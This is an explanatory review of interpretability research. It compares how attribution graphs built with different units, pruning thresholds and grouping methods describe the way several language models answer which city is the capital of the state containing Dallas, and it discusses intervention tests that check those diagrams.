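To find out whether pruning removed something important, researchers have to change what it removed. *DifFRACT* did this on a small scale for a feature that responds to reflections. Suppressing its strongest source in the graph removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. Suppressing two features with about 1% as much direct effect left all 85 unchanged. This result supports ranking features by direct effect, but the test wouldn't detect, say, 40 weak features that matter only together. To detect those, researchers would have to suppress all the pruned features at once and compare the result with suppressing a random set of the same size.

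Besides changing a supernode's members separately, researchers can catch a bad grouping by shuffling the labels. Birardi and Paulo kept the features of the hand-made Dallas diagram but mixed up which box each belonged to, and none of the 49 swaps worked. Failed swaps can also show that a label is too broad. When Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Windows with Oculus by amplifying only the features labelled as the company, the model produced "Rift", the product's name, instead of the founder's name, so the features in that box apparently represented the product.

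Missing paths are the hardest errors to catch. Suppose feature A raises the answer's score by 3 through feature B and by 2 through feature C, but the diagram shows only the path through B. Suppressing A lowers the score by 5. The direction of this change agrees with the diagram, so the diagram passes the usual test. If B is held at its normal value while A is suppressed, the score should not change according to the diagram, but it falls by 2, which reveals the missing path through C.

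Even this test can miss a path when the model has backup mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions in such cases, which sometimes means changing two things at once. *DifFRACT* found a feature that seems to stop FLUX.1 schnell from drawing cats when the prompt asks for a dog. Reversing that feature alone produced no cats in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one. Doing both, at lower strengths, turned the dog into a cat in 13 of 36 images. Someone who tested the features only one at a time might have removed the cat-blocking feature from the diagram as irrelevant.

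Constrained patching can't detect a path that works by changing where the model attends. This could matter for the word "National", which may affect the acronym mainly through attention. Suppressing its features twice, once with attention frozen and once with attention free to change, would test this directly.

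## One question drawn several ways: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Researchers have traced how models from four families name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Nearly all their accounts include Texas, but they differ on whether Texas is a separate step from Dallas, whether there is also a direct route to Austin, and what the word "capital" contributes. Some of these differences probably come from the models, but at least one comes almost entirely from how researchers grouped the parts.

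### The two-step account

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether Haiku works out the state first or has just memorised a similar sentence. In their graph, Dallas features activate Texas features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. These and the Texas features together promote "Austin".

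Experiments on the original model supported this account. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. The team had finalized the labels and groups before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust the diagram to fit the results.

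They also traced the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas, then replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the California features from the Oakland one. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Some similar swaps needed a stronger intervention, and in those cases the new features represented something other than a US state.

The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues say this "shortcut" coexists with the two-step reasoning, but they don't measure how much each route contributes. Their tests can't show this either, because they didn't hold the Texas features steady while suppressing Dallas.

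The Dallas prompt is also a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues found attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those.

### The same neurons, grouped twice

Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same question and traced the answer through neurons. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens. They then picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions from the resulting 257 and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

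The team call it striking that these groups match the Haiku diagram, given the different model and units. The match is less striking because they already knew the Haiku diagram when they chose which neurons to include, fewer than a tenth of them. Some neurons also fit their groups only loosely. Of the two in the "Dallas" group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Someone could reasonably move the second to the "Texas" group, and the diagram's first step would then start from a neuron that responds mainly to Houston.

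Steering gives better support, because every group except "state" could change Llama's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made it name the capitals of other states. Varying a single "say a capital" neuron also switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about different cities.

In their later paper on ADAG, the automatic grouping method, Arora and colleagues traced the same model with the same method and cut-off, but used an algorithm to sort the neurons from all 50 questions into 64 groups. One group, labelled "Dallas Texas", covers two boxes that were separate in the hand-made diagram.

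Merging Dallas and Texas into one box hides the step between them, which is half of the two-step account. It also hides the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, because an arrow from the box to Austin could start at either the city or the state. ADAG probably merged them because it groups neurons that depend on the same words and promote the same answers. Neurons for Dallas and Texas would do both here, since the word "Dallas" is the question's only clue to Texas.

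Switching off whole groups shows how much each one matters. The table gives the probability of the right answer for three of the questions.

| Right answer | Normally | City-and-state group off | Main capital group off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 96.5% | 52.7% | At most 0.2% |
| Sacramento | About 94% | 89.1% | At most 0.5% |
| Atlanta | About 34% | 5.5% | At most 0.2% |

The normal figures for Sacramento and Atlanta are estimates, based on groups that made little difference when switched off.

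The capital group, labelled "capital city first token", was decisive in all three. Without it, Llama answered with the name of the state. The city-and-state groups had less consistent effects. Switching off "Los Angeles California" barely affected the answer "Sacramento", perhaps because other groups also carry information about California.

On the third question, Llama normally gives a higher probability to "Georgia" than to "Atlanta", so it seems to find the state but not go on to the capital. Switching off the group labelled "Georgia Savannah" made "Georgia" even more likely, which is unexpected given the group's label.

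Most of the groups in the Dallas graph had little effect when switched off individually. ADAG's steering results cover 25 groups, and switching off any one of 23 of them left Austin at about 88% or higher. Some of these had labels for unrelated places, such as "Hawaii Hilo". The main diagram leaves out much of this by showing only the 50 strongest arrows between groups.

The labels also vary within the paper. One group is labeled "Huntington state names" in the steering results but "West North" in the list of descriptions. Another is "not[western southern capitals]" in one place and "not[Arkansas Wisconsin]" in the other. Both labels in each pair refer to the same neurons, but they would give a reader different ideas of what those neurons do.

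### Scoring the labels

ADAG's label scores for this circuit come from eight hand-made groups, not its own 64. These are the six groups from the neuron paper, plus "location" and "say a location". For each group, the table gives the expert's and the language model's scores for descriptions of what activates the group and how it affects the output.

| Group | Activation: expert | Activation: model | Output: expert | Output: model |
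|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The expert did better than the model on activation for all three "say" groups. The model did at least as well as the expert on output for every group, though its figures are the best of 20 attempts.

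The "Say Austin" group has the model's lowest output score, even though its name describes an effect on the output. The score covers the whole set of questions, and these neurons probably do other things when the answer isn't Austin. One of them, for example, responds to words ending in "un". A label can be right for the Dallas question and still describe the neurons poorly in general.

Arora and colleagues also ran ADAG on Qwen3 32B and found a cleaner circuit, despite the larger number of neurons. Its group for this question has the label "Austin Dallas capital". Switching the group off reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%. The label mentions Dallas and Austin but not Texas, so someone reading only the labels would have no reason to think that the model used the state.

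### A hundred capitals in Gemma

Patel and colleagues traced the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, using per-layer transcoders. Their node threshold of 0.4 left 42 features.

The features include some for Dallas and Texas, and one that promotes the names of capital cities. Another responds to "capital" in its financial sense, in text about loans and markets. The language model that groups the features has instructions to merge those for irrelevant senses of a word into a fallback group, such as "capital (general)". A reader might mistake that group for part of the reasoning about cities, although it represents the financial sense.

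The team then ran their pipeline on 100 questions of this kind, half about US states and half about countries. It produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two others, the graph contained the right features but the pipeline hadn't grouped them. In the last one, the pruned graph didn't contain those features. Raising the threshold for that prompt would show whether pruning had removed them.

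Suppressing the intermediate group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised it, both for questions Gemma normally got right and for ones it got wrong. Gemma therefore seems to have had some useful information about the state or country even when it failed, much as Llama did with Georgia. Patel and colleagues plotted each prompt separately but gave no average effect, and they didn't report a control with random features like the one Birardi and Paulo used.

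The figure of 97 partly reflects the grouping instructions, which the team wrote with this kind of question in mind. The paper uses the Dallas prompt to explain how fine the groups should be. Neighbouring southern states may share a box, but Texas should keep its own. The instructions also protect intermediate reasoning steps and recommend "say California" over "say a place". They list "containment verb" as an example of a group to remove, a description that would fit the word "containing" in all of these prompts.

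Group names have to come from the feature descriptions, so none of this could create a Texas group that the descriptions didn't support. But it does make the group easier to recover than it would be on an unfamiliar task, where nobody would know in advance which distinctions to keep.

Finding a Texas group also doesn't by itself show that the model used Texas as a step, because Texas features might be active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas. The steering results are therefore better evidence than the count of 97. Running the pipeline on prompts such as "The mayor of Dallas is" would show how often a Texas group appears when the answer doesn't require identifying the state.

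### Adding attention

In the original wording, "Dallas" and "is" are separate tokens, and the model has to produce its answer at "is". Attention must therefore carry information about Dallas, Texas or Austin from the first position to the second.

Lin and colleagues published a version of the Dallas graph for Qwen3-1.7B in which attention units have their own nodes. The features listed for each unit could show whether "is" draws on the Dallas token because of the city's name or because the model has already identified the state. But they present the graph as an example of a new tool and don't interpret it.

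Attention nodes also lengthen the path. An arrow from Texas to "say Austin" can become two arrows with an attention node between them. A reader counting boxes would find an extra step, even if the model's computation were the same.

### What changes between the drawings

The table puts the main versions side by side. A dash means that the detail doesn't appear with the example.

| Source | Model | Units | Threshold | Grouping | Nodes shown | Mechanism claimed |
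|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, original study | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cross-layer transcoder features | – | By hand | 6 groups | Dallas to Texas, then Texas and "capital" to Austin, plus a shortcut |
| Arora and colleagues, neuron paper | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neurons | 0.5% of the top five scores | By hand | 23 of 257 neurons, in 6 groups | The same two steps |
| Arora and colleagues, ADAG | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neurons | 0.5% of the top five scores | Algorithm, 64 groups | Groups joined by the 50 strongest arrows | Dallas and Texas together, with groups for and against particular answers |
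| Patel and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Per-layer transcoder features | 0.4 of influence | Language model | 42 features before grouping | Texas as an intermediate step |
| Lindsey and colleagues, joint review | Gemma-2-2B | Transcoder features | – | – | – | Texas step, plus shortcuts |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Transcoder features and attention units | – | – | – | None stated |

The most consistent finding is that the models represent the intermediate state, Texas, and that changing this representation can change the answer. Interventions in Haiku, Llama and Gemma all support this, although they use different units and choose them in different ways. The evidence that Texas comes after Dallas as a separate step is weaker, and is strongest in Haiku, where suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features.

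The direct route is much less certain. Lindsey and colleagues report one in Haiku, and the joint review reports several in Gemma. The hand-made account of Llama doesn't discuss one, and ADAG's merged group would hide it. The 100-question test checked only whether the intermediate group was present, so it doesn't show how many answers could also have come through a direct route.

The role of "capital" also varies. In Haiku, the word starts a separate path of features that joins the Texas path near the end. In Llama, the capital neurons act more like a switch between naming the capital and naming the state. These descriptions may be compatible, because a model that represents the state but no longer represents the request for a capital might answer "Texas". But they suggest different places where the model retrieves "Austin", and nobody has tested that difference directly.

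The prompts also differ in ways that could affect the circuit. The joint review used "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Language models process text from left to right, so with this wording the model reaches "Dallas" before "capital". In the original wording, "capital" comes first, so the model could start computing "Austin" at the Dallas token. Even the same model might therefore use different shortcuts for the two prompts. Llama also received a full question in a chat format, followed by "Answer:".

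### A controlled comparison

To find out how much the apparent mechanism depends on how the graph is drawn, researchers would need to explain the same output from the same model and prompt each time. They could then change the units, the pruning rule or the grouping one at a time, keeping the number of nodes similar. They should run the same tests on the original model for each version, such as suppressing the Texas group and measuring the effect on "Austin".

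The two Llama diagrams come close to isolating the effect of grouping. They use the same model, questions, tracing method and cut-off, so grouping almost certainly caused the merger of Dallas and Texas. They don't match perfectly, because the hand-made version used only 23 neurons and the team had manually excluded another 12 from their circuits.

The nearest comparison of units is in an appendix by Patel and colleagues, who ran their pipeline on the same 100 questions in Gemma with neurons instead of transcoder features. They took care to match the text samples used to describe each unit, and wrote separate descriptions for a neuron's positive and negative activity.

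For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder graph has a Vermont group and the neuron graph doesn't. For a question about Wilmington, the neuron graph lacks the groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey. These examples show that changing the units can remove a step from the diagram, but the appendix doesn't report how often the intermediate state was missing across the 100 questions.

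The tracing software also changed, and the neuron graphs had more than three times as many nodes. Vermont could be missing because no neuron represents it cleanly, or because such neurons exist but fell below the cut-off or the language model left them ungrouped. Searching the ungrouped neurons for Vermont would help to separate these explanations. The team did a similar search for the three transcoder graphs where the intermediate step was missing.

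Nobody seems to have published a comparison that traces the Dallas question through cross-layer features, per-layer features and neurons in one model and tests all three with the same interventions. Most of the tools exist, since the circuit-tracer library already supports both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders.
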